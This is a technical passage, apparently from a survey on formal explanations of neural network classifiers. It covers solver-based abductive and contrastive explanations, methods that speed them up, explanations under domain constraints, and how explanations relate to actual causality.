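The algorithm needs one solver query per feature. Each query tests whether a set of features suffices, which is co-NP-complete in general. Running the network on a counterexample quickly confirms it, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples efficiently. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider.

A linear classifier has no ReLUs and needs no binary variables. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) note in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* that the whole algorithm takes polynomial time for such models. For neural networks, the running time can rise steeply as layers are added. Queiroz and colleagues timed the standard algorithm on heart disease data with 13 features. For a fixed set of cases, it took 10 seconds in total on a network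 with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, 70 seconds with three hidden layers, and 3,318 seconds with four.

### How much of the input space a proof covers

The strongest proofs cover the whole input space, meaning every combination of values within the features' ranges, including combinations that domain constraints would rule out. This makes explanations longer and slower to find. If some pixels of an image can vary, the predicted class must stay the same whatever values they take, even random noise, so many other pixels may have to stay fixed.

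A proof can instead cover part of the input space, such as all inputs with x₁ in the lower half of its range. The network is often simpler there, but the guarantee holds only for that part. Checking every part restores the full guarantee but takes more queries.

The most common way to handle images is to let each feature move only a small distance ε from its value in the input. The proof then covers only a small ball around the input, which changes what the explanation means. The proof allows a pixel outside the explanation to get slightly lighter or darker, but not to take an arbitrary value.

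The three-input network, with inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, shows how much this matters. The table lists the explanations of its "yes" for (1, 1, 0) within balls of different sizes.

| Radius ε | Features that must stay fixed |
|---|---|
| less than 0.375 | none |
| at least 0.375 but less than 0.75 | either x₁ or x₂ |
| 0.75 or more | both x₁ and x₂ |

With a radius of 0.3, the explanation is empty. The network still depends on x₁ and x₂, but no change that small can alter its prediction. An explanation within a ball therefore partly measures how robust the prediction is, and two explanations are comparable only if they use the same radius. Even the smallest ball covers inputs outside the data, unlike the sample-based rules of Rudin and Shaposhnik.

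### Faster proofs for the whole space

Two studies from early 2026 speed up the solver queries while keeping the full guarantee. Both produce the same explanations as the standard algorithm.

Queiroz and colleagues cut the range of a feature in half and check each half separately. If x₁ in the three-input network is 0, then x₁ + x₂ − 1 is never positive and x₃ − x₁ is never negative. This fixes whether each neuron is on or off, so the solver needs no binary variable for either. The same happens when x₁ is 1. A feature can stay free only if neither half contains a counterexample. Since the number of pieces doubles with each feature they split, they split at most three, which they choose at random.

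Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, try to avoid using the solver. Much as Thrun did in the 1990s, they calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer. To test whether x₃ can be free when x₁ and x₂ are 1, the program finds that x₃ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0. The second neuron therefore always outputs 0 and the score is always 2, which proves without the solver that x₃ can be free.

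These ranges can be too wide. In an example from the study, x₁ lies between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and the output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The first neuron can reach 1.2 and the second 0.5, which gives an upper limit of 1.7. But the true maximum is 1.4, because the first neuron reaches its limit only when x₂ is 0.5 and the second only when x₂ is 0.2. If the ranges don't settle a query, the program calls the solver and uses the ranges to tighten the constraints and remove binary variables.

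The table shows total times for several explanations. The figures for slicing are for three split features.

| Method | Data (number of features) | Layers × neurons per layer | Standard algorithm | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | Heart-Statlog (13) | 4 × 16 | 3,318 s | 1,974 s |
| Slicing | Australian (14) | 4 × 16 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |
| Slicing | Auto (25) | 4 × 16 | 387 s | 460 s |
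| Bound propagation | Digits (64) | 6 × 12 | 3,505 s | 376 s |
| Bound propagation | MNIST digits (784) | 6 × 8 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |
| Bound propagation | MNIST digits (784) | 4 × 8 | 1,456 s | 2,444 s |

Slicing never helped networks with two hidden layers, and its effect on larger networks was erratic. Queiroz and colleagues link the gains to the number of binary variables removed, but Heart-Statlog gained slightly more than the Australian dataset even though slicing removed only 5% of its binary variables, compared with 23% for Australian. The features to split on were chosen at random, so a better way of choosing them might make the gains more consistent.

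Bound propagation reduced the average time per explanation from 19 seconds to 2 for the larger Digits network, and from 459 seconds to 126 for the larger MNIST network. On MNIST, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent calculating ranges and rewriting constraints. A more efficient program might do this much faster.

These networks are tiny by current standards, but the deep relational machines of Srinivasan and colleagues had hidden layers of about the same size. Proofs may therefore be feasible for at least the smaller machines, though some had up to nine times as many inputs as the MNIST networks. Neither study reports how long the explanations were, so it is unclear whether anyone could read the ones for MNIST.

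### Larger networks in a small ball

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels at once by treating the network's confidence as a budget. It calculates linear bounds on how far each rival class i could gain on the predicted class c. From these it gets a starting value bᵢ, which is negative if c is safely ahead, and a cost cᵢⱼ, the most that freeing pixel j could help class i. The program may free a whole set A of pixels if

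max over i ≠ c of (bᵢ + Σⱼ∈A cᵢⱼ) ≤ 0

In their example, the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Freeing pixel 1 uses 2 of the first budget and 8 of the second, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. The program frees pixel 3 first because it uses at most 30% of either budget, the lowest maximum of the three. It can then free pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would bring the first total to 12, which exceeds the budget of 10, so that pixel stays fixed.

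The program adds up the pixels' effects, so it accounts for pixels that are harmless separately but not together. The bounds are conservative, so every pixel the program frees is safe to free, but it may keep some unnecessarily. To tighten the bounds, the program first assumes that only a few pixels change at once, frees what it can, and recalculates.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, which tests groups of pixels with an exact solver. They also ran VeriX+ on FAME's results to remove any features that weren't needed. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the traffic signs. The averages exclude images for which no change within these limits could alter the predicted class.

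| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

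FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. The exact check afterwards removed few features, so the cautious bounds seem to have kept few unnecessary ones here. But 114 pixels is about 15% of an MNIST image, which is too many to read as a logical rule, so one would have to look at them as a picture.

The largest test was on a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, compared with fewer than 6 without the repeated recalculation. For the full method, which ends with a check of each remaining pixel, Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of 241 free pixels. That check can only increase the number of free pixels, so the two averages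 presumably cover different images. By either average, more than half of the pixels had to stay fixed to guarantee that changing the brightness of the others by less than 1% would not change the class.

### From fixed values to ranges and relations

An abductive explanation such as "height 180 cm and age 56" applies to very few patients. Rocha Filho and colleagues widen each value into a range, for example 175 to 185 cm and 50 to 60 years. For each feature in the explanation, a solver finds the nearest values above and below at which the class could change, and the range stops just short of them.

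Widening one range leaves less room for the others. Suppose the inputs of the three-input network can again take any value from 0 to 1, and the explanation is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. With x₂ fixed, x₁ can go down to just above 0.25. But if x₁ can be that low, x₂ can hardly drop below 1. The researchers' second method, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way, then extends the ranges as far as they will go. Starting with half of the available room gives x₁ > 0.4375 and x₂ > 0.8125, a more useful rule.

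The tests used twelve data sets with 4 to 34 features and networks with one hidden layer. An explanation took between 0.2 and 5 seconds on average. The largest gain in coverage over the simpler method was 73%, on a data set of 214 glass samples, but there the average explanation still covered only 2.5 samples, up from 1.5. On the data set with 34 features, explanations covered almost no samples other than the ones they were generated for.

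Ranges also can't express how features depend on one another. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, allow explanations of any shape, and make the search easier by fixing neurons instead of features. For (1, 1, 0), the first neuron of the three-input network is on and the second is off. If both stay that way, the score is simply 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and this explanation follows:

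x₁ + x₂ > 1.25 and x₃ ≤ x₁

The second condition keeps the second neuron off, so the explanation covers only part of the input space. For example, it doesn't apply to the input (0.5, 1, 1), which also gets a "yes" but switches the second neuron on. The proof still holds for the original network because the condition is part of the explanation. Another option is to set which state the solver tries first for each neuron, which saves time without excluding any inputs.

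Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons on images, and up to 8 layers on medical data, with a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. An earlier method without these aids was running out of time at about four layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and the traffic signs, but timed out on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. A mixed strategy leaves a neuron unfixed if its state differs between the input and a similar input that the network classifies differently. This strategy was usually among the two fastest.

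Surprisingly, fixing neurons did not make the explanations narrower in practice. On heart attack data, for networks with up to four layers, every explanation found by guiding the solver lay inside the one found by fixing all the neurons. The researchers suggest that the simpler constraints are easier to generalise from.

The new methods were faster than VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, on everything except the heart attack data. VeriX ran faster with a larger radius because a larger ball contains more counterexamples, which makes it quicker to show that a feature must stay fixed.

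This flexibility makes the formulas larger. They can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for those from VeriX, so users see them only through pictures, such as one that shows how far each pixel in an image of a digit can darken before the guarantee no longer holds.

### Proofs about prototypes

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) explains predictions in terms of prototypes, because people don't think about photographs one pixel at a time. Prototypes are parts of training images that a network has learned to use for comparison. The network scores how strongly each prototype appears in a new image, then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class.

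In one example, a network uses five prototypes to tell royal penguins from emperor penguins. For one image, the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's yellow neck patch scores 3, and the other three prototypes score 2 or less. The totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, so the network predicts royal. Networks of this kind usually explain a prediction by showing the prototypes with the highest scores, here the royal beak. But another image could have the same royal beak score and also score 7 for the neck patch and 6 for an emperor's beak. The network would then predict emperor, by 137 to 115.

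An explanation with a proof also has to show how high the other scores can be. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores more than 3, the prediction is always royal penguin. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but the explanation has to include it to show how weak that evidence is.

Such a proof covers every image whose scores meet the conditions. It involves only the last, simple layers of the network, so it needs no solver. The approach therefore works on much larger image networks than the methods above, but its explanations are long. A guarantee needed an average of 9 prototypes for MNIST, 41 for CIFAR-10 and 239 for photographs of 200 bird species, so the ten highest-scoring prototypes, a typical number to show users, were usually not enough.

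Soria and colleagues also tried using the distances between prototypes and image regions to limit the remaining scores. For CIFAR-10, this reduced the average to 9 comparisons between a region and a prototype. For the bird photographs, the explanation needed 671 comparisons when the network was right and all 98,000 when it was wrong. A very long explanation may therefore indicate that the prediction is unreliable. The prototypes have no names, so a user has to work out whether one stands for a beak, a neck patch or something in the background.

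## How domain constraints change a proved explanation

A proof that covers every combination of feature values also covers combinations that can never occur. Census records, for example, list marital status and household role in separate columns. A solver that treats these columns as independent also checks how the network classifies an unmarried husband. If the network gives this impossible person a different class, he counts as a counterexample, and the explanation has to include marital status to exclude him, which makes it longer. A contrastive explanation, which describes a change that would alter the network's answer, might describe an impossible change, such as making a husband unmarried while keeping his household role as husband.

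### Leaving impossible inputs out of the proof

Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat a classifier as a function that has no value for impossible inputs. Let κ be a formula that is true of the possible inputs, and φ a formula that is true when the classifier answers "yes". An explanation of a "yes" is then a minimal set of feature values that guarantees

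κ → φ

This formula is true of every impossible input, so no impossible input can be a counterexample.

If κ ∧ φ were used instead of κ → φ, an explanation would have to guarantee that the input is possible as well as that the answer is "yes", because κ ∧ φ is false for impossible inputs. Gorji and Rubin show the difference with a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries. Their data has a yes-or-no feature for each category, such as seven features for seven age groups, and the constraint is that exactly one feature in each set is true. For one patient, κ ∧ φ led to an explanation that listed the values of all these features. With κ → φ, three conditions were enough: the patient's age group, a motor score and a pupil response.

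Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply the same idea to any classifier that a solver can handle, including neural networks, and extend it to contrastive explanations. As before, v is the input, c its class, N the network and F the set of all inputs. A constrained abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features for which

∀x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X and x satisfies the constraints, then N(x) = c

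A constrained contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y for which

∃x ∈ F: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∉ Y, x satisfies the constraints, and N(x) ≠ c

The constrained definitions add only the requirement that x satisfy the constraints. A solver can therefore use the same algorithms as in the unconstrained case, with the constraints added to its query.

### The three-input network with a constraint

Suppose x₁ implies x₂ in the three-input network from the previous section. Then no possible input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This adds one linear constraint, x₁ ≤ x₂, to the solver's problem.

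Without the constraint, the explanation for (1, 1, 0) was {x₁, x₂}. The deletion algorithm kept x₂ fixed because (1, 0, 0) gets a "no". The constraint rules out that input, so x₂ can be freed. Freeing x₃ as well still leaves no counterexample, so the explanation shrinks to {x₁}.

| Input | Abductive, before | Abductive, after | Contrastive, before | Contrastive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁} | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁} |
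| (1, 1, 1) | {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₁}, {x₃} | {x₂}, {x₁, x₃} | {x₁, x₃} |
| (0, 0, 1) | {x₁, x₃} | {x₃} | {x₁}, {x₃} | {x₃} |

All the abductive explanations get shorter because, among the possible inputs, the network outputs "yes" exactly when x₁ or x₃ is 1. The contrastive explanations get longer. For (1, 1, 1), changing x₂ alone used to be enough to get a "no", but that produces the impossible input (1, 0, 1), so at least two features must now change.

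This pattern is general, because constraints only remove inputs. A set of features that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the possible ones, though some of those features may now be unnecessary. Every unconstrained abductive explanation therefore contains a constrained one, which may be shorter. For contrastive explanations, any change that leads to a possible input was also available without the constraints. Each constrained contrastive explanation therefore contains an unconstrained one, and the constrained explanation may be longer.

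Neither statement works in reverse. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a classifier outputs "yes" if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the only unconstrained explanation is {a, b}. If the constraints require a and b to both be 1 whenever c is 0, then {c} is an explanation, which shares no feature with {a, b}. Another of their classifiers tests whether the sum of a, b and c is odd. For (1, 1, 1), changing any one feature changes the output. If a and b must always be equal, they can only change together, which never affects the output, so {c} is the only contrastive explanation left.

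### An example about income

Yu and colleagues also give the example of a short rule list that predicts income from a simplified version of the Adult census data. It predicts at least $50,000 for anyone who is married. Among the rest, it predicts less than $50,000 for men who are not husbands and at least $50,000 for everyone else.

One man in the data is separated and has the household role "not in family", so the list predicts less than $50,000. Without constraints, the explanation must include his marital status, household role and sex. But in this small extract, every man who is not in a family is separated. With that as a constraint, his role and sex determine his marital status, so the explanation can omit it.

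Without constraints, changing his status to "married" is a contrastive explanation by itself. The constraint excludes this, since he would then be a married man who is not in a family. His status and role have to change together, for example to a married husband. (This also requires the constraint that husbands are married. Otherwise, changing his role to "husband" while he remained separated would be enough.)

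### Where the constraints come from

The safest constraints follow from what the features mean. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes an algorithm that generates them automatically for numerical and categorical features. If a model uses the conditions "age over 40" and "age over 50", the algorithm adds the constraint that "age over 50" implies "age over 40". Definitions of relational features also provide such constraints, such as the definition of naphthalene in terms of fused benzene rings. Experts can supply further constraints. *Theories*, a documentation page for the explanation software PyXAI, describes this option alongside constraints derived from feature types.

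Yu and colleagues instead mine constraints from the data. Their program removes the column with the classes and treats each value of each remaining feature as if it were a class to predict. For the household role "husband", it might find:

Married ∧ Male → Husband

A solver looks for short rules of this kind that have no exceptions in the training data. To avoid finding the same constraint twice, the program blocks other forms of each rule. For example, the rule above also means that a married person who is not a husband is not male, so the program blocks that form.

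The researchers tested the rule-finding program on 24 public datasets. They divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the data. When they limited rules to five conditions, counting the conclusion as one, the program found an average of 1,964 rules per version. It took less than 30 seconds on all but three versions.

On held-out data, the rules had an average accuracy of over 99%, where accuracy is the share of all examples that don't violate the rule. A rule can score well on this measure and still be unreliable. If its conditions hold for only 2% of examples, at most 2% can violate it, so it scores at least 98% even if it is wrong every time it applies. Small error rates also add up across rules. If 2,000 rules each exclude 1% of new examples, new examples violate 20 of them on average.

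A single explanation usually depends on far fewer rules. To find them, Yu and colleagues first check whether the explanation holds without any constraints. If it doesn't, they remove the rules one at a time, use the solver to check whether the explanation still holds, and put a rule back only if the proof fails without it. The remaining rules form a minimal set that the user can examine. If the set has three rules and each excludes 1% of new examples, the proof applies to at least 97% of them, although the exceptions could be concentrated among the cases the explanation is about.

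Readers also need the list of rules to judge how short an explanation really is. In the income example, the shorter explanation has two conditions instead of three, but readers have to know the rule about men outside families to see why two are enough.

### Results for binarized networks

Yu and colleagues tested constrained explanations on three kinds of model, including binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. The networks had at most 64 neurons in a layer and were about 80% accurate on average. For each test example, they searched for up to 20 of the smallest explanations. The table gives the average size of the smallest one for the networks on three of the datasets.

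| Dataset | Abductive, without constraints | Abductive, with constraints | Contrastive, without constraints | Contrastive, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Lending (loans) | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

On the Adult dataset, constraints removed more than half the conditions from the average abductive explanation. The largest reductions across all the datasets were from 17 features to 2. Contrastive explanations grew less on average, but in one case the smallest contrastive explanation grew from 2 features to 13. Many of the small changes that seemed to alter a prediction must therefore have produced inputs that the mined rules exclude.

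With the constraints, the average time to compute an abductive explanation of a network's prediction fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds, while the time for a contrastive one rose from 179 to 199. LIME, Anchor and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features, all took more than 11 seconds on the same networks.

Yu and colleagues then used the solver to check the explanations from these three methods. They counted an explanation as correct if its features were enough to guarantee the network's prediction. For LIME and SHAP, which give every feature a weight, they used only the features whose weights supported the prediction.

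| Method | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Geng and colleagues found exceptions to most rules from Anchors, but some of those exceptions may have described people who could not exist. When Yu and colleagues excluded impossible combinations of feature values in their experiment, most of Anchors' apparent errors disappeared, but almost a third of its explanations still failed.

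The comparison between methods is less informative because longer explanations pass this test more easily, and a list of all the features always passes. Yu and colleagues found that most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained unnecessary features.

### When a constraint is false

If a constraint has exceptions, the proof does not cover them. Suppose the input (1, 0, 0) occurs, violating the constraint that x₁ implies x₂. The rule "if x₁ is 1, the answer is yes" is wrong for this input, because the network's answer is "no".

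The income example has the same weakness. The constraint that men outside a family are separated comes from an extract of six records. A married man who lives apart from his family violates it. He fits the explanation "male and not in family", which is supposed to guarantee a prediction below $50,000, but the rule list predicts at least $50,000 because he is married.

A false constraint can also hide a useful contrastive explanation. If someone could change x₂ alone, the constrained method would not show that doing so is enough to change the prediction. A false constraint can make other methods look better than they are, because the solver excludes real counterexamples to their explanations.

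The worst case is an example that violates a constraint. Fixing all its features leaves no input that satisfies the constraints, so the solver finds no counterexample to any class and could "prove" all of them. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the example satisfies the constraints. With thousands of mined rules, a program would have to check this assumption for every new example.

### Valid explanations that mention unread features

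Even true constraints can lead to strange explanations. In *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud consider a classifier that uses only f₁ and outputs "yes" when f₁ is 0. The constraint is that f₁ implies f₂. If f₂ is 0, then f₁ must be 0, so "f₂ = 0" guarantees a "yes" and is a valid explanation, although the classifier doesn't use f₂.

Suppose a classifier has two features, "is a husband" and "is married", and answers "yes" for everyone who is not a husband. For an unmarried woman, "not a husband" is a valid explanation, but so is "not married", because every husband is married. Cooper and Amgoud call explanations like "not married" superfluous. They are logically correct, but only because of how the features are related in the world.

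Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise finished tic-tac-toe games that X has won. In one game, X has filled the top row and O has the two bottom corners. Once the constraints include the rules about taking turns, one explanation is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and O has the bottom right corner, with no mention of where X has played.

The explanation makes sense to someone who knows the game. Every line through O's corner contains an empty square, so that mark can't be part of a winning line. With three squares empty, O has made at most three moves, so it has at most two other marks, too few to win. The game isn't a draw either, because the board isn't full. But a user who wants to know what the decision tree tests would learn little from the explanation.

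Domain constraints can make some explanations redundant. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for anyone who is female or pregnant, and the constraint is that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "female" and "pregnant" are both valid explanations. But "female" covers every case that "pregnant" covers, so "pregnant" adds nothing.

The number of explanations can also grow exponentially. One of Cooper and Amgoud's examples amounts to an exam that students pass if they answer at least half of the questions correctly. The classifier uses only whether a student passed. With ten questions, a student who got everything right has one explanation made up only of "passed" and 252 others, each made up of five correct answers. With 20 questions, there are 184,756 explanations made up of ten correct answers.

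Even someone who wants only one explanation may get a longer one when constraints are added. If the deletion algorithm tries to free "passed" first, it succeeds, because the ten correct answers guarantee a pass. It then frees questions until five are left and returns those five, none of which the classifier uses. Without constraints, it would have returned only "passed". There is always a constrained explanation at least as short as the unconstrained one, but the algorithm may not find it.

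### Choosing explanations by coverage

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare explanations by their coverage, the set of possible inputs they apply to. For a set E of feature values, this is

cov(E) = {x ∈ F : x satisfies the constraints and has all the values in E}

An explanation is rejected if another valid one covers all the same inputs and more. "Not a husband" covers everyone that "not married" covers, and married women too, so "not married" is rejected. "Female" replaces "pregnant" for the same reason. In the exam, "passed" covers every student who passed, while a list of five questions covers only the students who answered those five correctly, so all 252 longer explanations are rejected.

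Some explanations have the same coverage. For example, if two features always have the same value, an explanation can use either or both without changing its coverage. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define two stricter versions. The minimal version removes unnecessary features, and the preferred version also keeps only one explanation from each group with equal coverage.

However, preferring wider coverage doesn't always select the features that the classifier reads. If two features always have the same value, the preferred version may include the one that the classifier doesn't read. An unread feature can also be chosen because it covers more cases. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for husbands and for wives, and under the constraints someone is married exactly when they are a husband or a wife. For a husband, "married" covers more people than "husband", so the method keeps "married" and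 rejects "husband", even though the classifier reads "husband" and never reads "married". An explanation with wide coverage is useful for predicting the classifier's answers, but it doesn't necessarily identify what caused a particular answer.

Wider coverage can also mean a longer explanation. For the patient with a head injury, Gorji and Rubin found two explanations. One has three conditions and applies only to patients in the first of the seven age groups. The other replaces the age condition with two, "not in group 6" and "not in group 7", so it has four conditions but applies to five age groups. In the preprint of their study, *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) considered requiring the widest coverage but kept both explanations, because the requirement would have ruled out the shorter one.

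The drawback of keeping everything is that there can be many explanations. For the tic-tac-toe board, the preprint reports 8 explanations without constraints, 11 when the constraints prohibited a square from holding both an X and an O, and 46 when they included the rules about taking turns.

Coverage is also hard to compute. Testing whether an explanation is sufficient is already co-NP-complete. To prove that no other explanation covers more, a solver must find, for every wider candidate, a possible input for which that candidate fails. Cooper and Amgoud show that this problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, a class that researchers believe is harder still. Finding one explanation takes at most n such tests for n features. Their results are theoretical and don't include running times for neural networks.

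Constraints can make explanations harder to find even without the coverage requirement. Finding an abductive explanation for a single decision tree is easy when the tree's conditions are independent, but hard in general under constraints, because even checking whether any input satisfies the constraints can be hard. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) points out that the conditions in a tree learned from numerical or categorical data are usually not independent.

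### Explanations that contradict each other

Checking explanations against only a sample of possible inputs takes less computation. With m examples and n features, finding a minimal explanation takes time proportional to mn², and finding one with the widest coverage takes time proportional to m²n². Ignoring constant factors, that is about 26,000 and 2.6 million basic steps for 101 examples and 16 features, which a computer can easily run in either case.

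The sample-based method loses coherence, because explanations that hold throughout a sample can still give a new input two different classes, as in the earlier example with two trains. Explanations proved over all possible inputs are always coherent, since the classifier gives each input only one class. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that recognises mammals. It might classify a mouse as a mammal because mice feed their young milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because eagles lay eggs. Both explanations could hold for every animal in a sample, but a platypus feeds its young milk and lays eggs, so they would give it two different classes.

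Amgoud and colleagues found a similar conflict in a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. "Gives milk" is enough to classify an antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to classify a crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the data format allows one that does. If a zoologist adds the domain constraint that no animal has feathers and gives milk, the explanations no longer conflict. No true constraint can rule out an animal that gives milk and lays eggs, because the platypus does both.

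Amgoud and colleagues also give two ways to guarantee coherence without constraints. One keeps only explanations that don't conflict with any valid sample-based explanation for another class. For the antelope, this gave an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, including that it has hair, four legs and a tail, and is not venomous. Dropping any one of the 14 would allow a conflict.

The other way is to train a decision tree that matches the classifier on the whole sample, then explain the tree over all inputs. Such a tree always exists, and its explanations are coherent because they all describe one model. For the zoo data, the tree first splits on whether the animal gives milk, which separates all the mammals from the rest. "Gives milk" is then still enough to explain the antelope's classification, while any explanation for the crow must include that it doesn't give milk. But the choice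 of tree is arbitrary, and another tree that fits the same 101 animals could give different explanations. The classifier might also label a new animal differently from both trees.

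## Why a faithful rule may not name a cause

A rule can match a network's toxicity prediction for every compound without identifying what caused the predictions or what makes a compound toxic. These are different questions, and a chemist might want to answer either one.

Suppose each compound in a family either has a ring, a nitro group and a chlorine atom, or has none of them. The nitro group makes the compounds toxic, but the network predicts toxicity from the chlorine atom alone. The rule "a compound with the ring is toxic" then has perfect fidelity to the network and also correctly identifies the toxic compounds. But if a chemist removed only the ring, the compound would still be toxic and the network would still predict that it is.

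### What the 2019 method leaves out

Srinivasan and colleagues list three limitations of LIME's approach, one of which is that it gives causality no explicit role. They suggest that the expert's relevance ordering might help indirectly, because non-causal explanations should have low relevance.

If an expert ranking of relations helps, it mainly helps identify what causes an outcome in the world, because experts rank relations by what they know about chemistry or medicine, not by what the network uses. The ranking can make it harder to identify what causes the network's predictions. For example, a model might rely on a patient's ID number. If a rule about the ID number and a rule about symptoms match the model's predictions equally often, a doctor's ranking will favour the symptoms, and the explanation will hide the model's fault.

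Srinivasan and colleagues write that properly causal explanations would require the program to test the network on counterfactual cases, such as the same compound without the ring. The network would also have to classify these cases accurately, and it might not, since nobody knew how well a deep relational machine performs on inputs very different from its training data.

The network's accuracy matters less for understanding the network than for learning what makes compounds toxic. Its output for the altered compound shows what the network does, even if that output is wrong about the compound's toxicity. But someone who only wants to understand the network should still be careful with strange inputs, because its behaviour there may have little to do with how it classifies real compounds.

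The questions must also be about altered compounds, not just altered input vectors, because some vectors describe impossible molecules, such as one with fused benzene rings but no benzene ring. Srinivasan and colleagues planned to use a second network to generate new examples for such tests. They also mention evidence that symbolic learning can suggest new experiments, which could help with the question about the world.

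### Actual causes and responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined precisely what it means for one particular event to cause another. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) applies their definition to classifiers. A feature value is a counterfactual cause of an output if changing it alone changes the output. It is an actual cause if there is a set Γ of other features, called a contingency set, such that changing only the features in Γ leaves the output the same, but changing the feature value as well alters it. Γ can be empty, so every counterfactual cause is also an actual cause.

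The responsibility of an actual cause measures its strength:

Resp(x) = 1 / (1 + |Γ|)

where Γ is the smallest contingency set for x. A feature value that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

In Bertossi's example, a classifier outputs 0 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first feature alone changes the output, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second feature has an effect if the third and fourth change too. If no smaller contingency set works, the second feature's responsibility is 1/3.

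For inputs of 0 or 1, the three-input network from the earlier sections answers "yes" exactly when x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1, or when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The table shows the responsibility of each feature for three "yes" answers.

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For (1, 1, 1), changing x₁ alone gives (0, 1, 1), and changing x₃ alone gives (1, 1, 0). Both still get a "yes". Changing both gives (0, 1, 0), which gets a "no", so each of x₁ and x₃ is a contingency set for the other.

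This calculation needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so its result applies only to the network, not to the outcome in the world. It is also slow for large inputs. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility is intractable even when every feature is either true or false.

### Is a sufficient reason a cause?

An abductive explanation lists feature values that are sufficient for a prediction. Liu and Lorini argue that such explanations are causal, though they don't sound like lists of causes. They draw on the philosophers Woodward and Hitchcock, who hold that a causal explanation cites a relationship that stays the same when someone intervenes on the things it relates. Liu and Lorini claim that existing explanations of classifiers rest on a version of this idea, applied to the classifier's decision.

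Their example is a loan applicant, Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The classifier accepts people who have a job and are either male or own property, so it rejects her. The abductive explanation is that she is not male and owns no property, because given those two facts, no change to her job or address would alter the decision. A contrastive explanation identifies what would have to change for her to get the loan. "Not male" is one, because changing that alone would be enough.

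Bertossi's definitions support this view as long as every combination of feature values is possible. An abductive explanation is minimal, so dropping any one of its features would allow an exception. The exception differs from the original input in the dropped feature, and perhaps in some features outside the explanation. Changing only those outside features would not alter the prediction, because the explanation guarantees it. Those outside features are therefore a contingency set, and the dropped feature is an actual cause.

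Every feature with responsibility 1 must appear in every abductive explanation, because leaving it free would let the prediction change. Causes with lower responsibility can be missing from an explanation. For (1, 1, 1), the explanation {x₁, x₂} omits x₃, although x₃ has the same responsibility as x₁.

One objection is that the view covers very little. Liu and Lorini treat a classifier as a simple causal system in which the only dependencies run from the inputs to a single output. They acknowledge that such a system doesn't raise questions about chains of causes or the difference between correlation and causation. But a neural network has many steps between input and output, and its input features have causes of their own. The classifier rejected Alice partly because she is a woman, but a bank can't infer from this whether women are less likely to repay loans.

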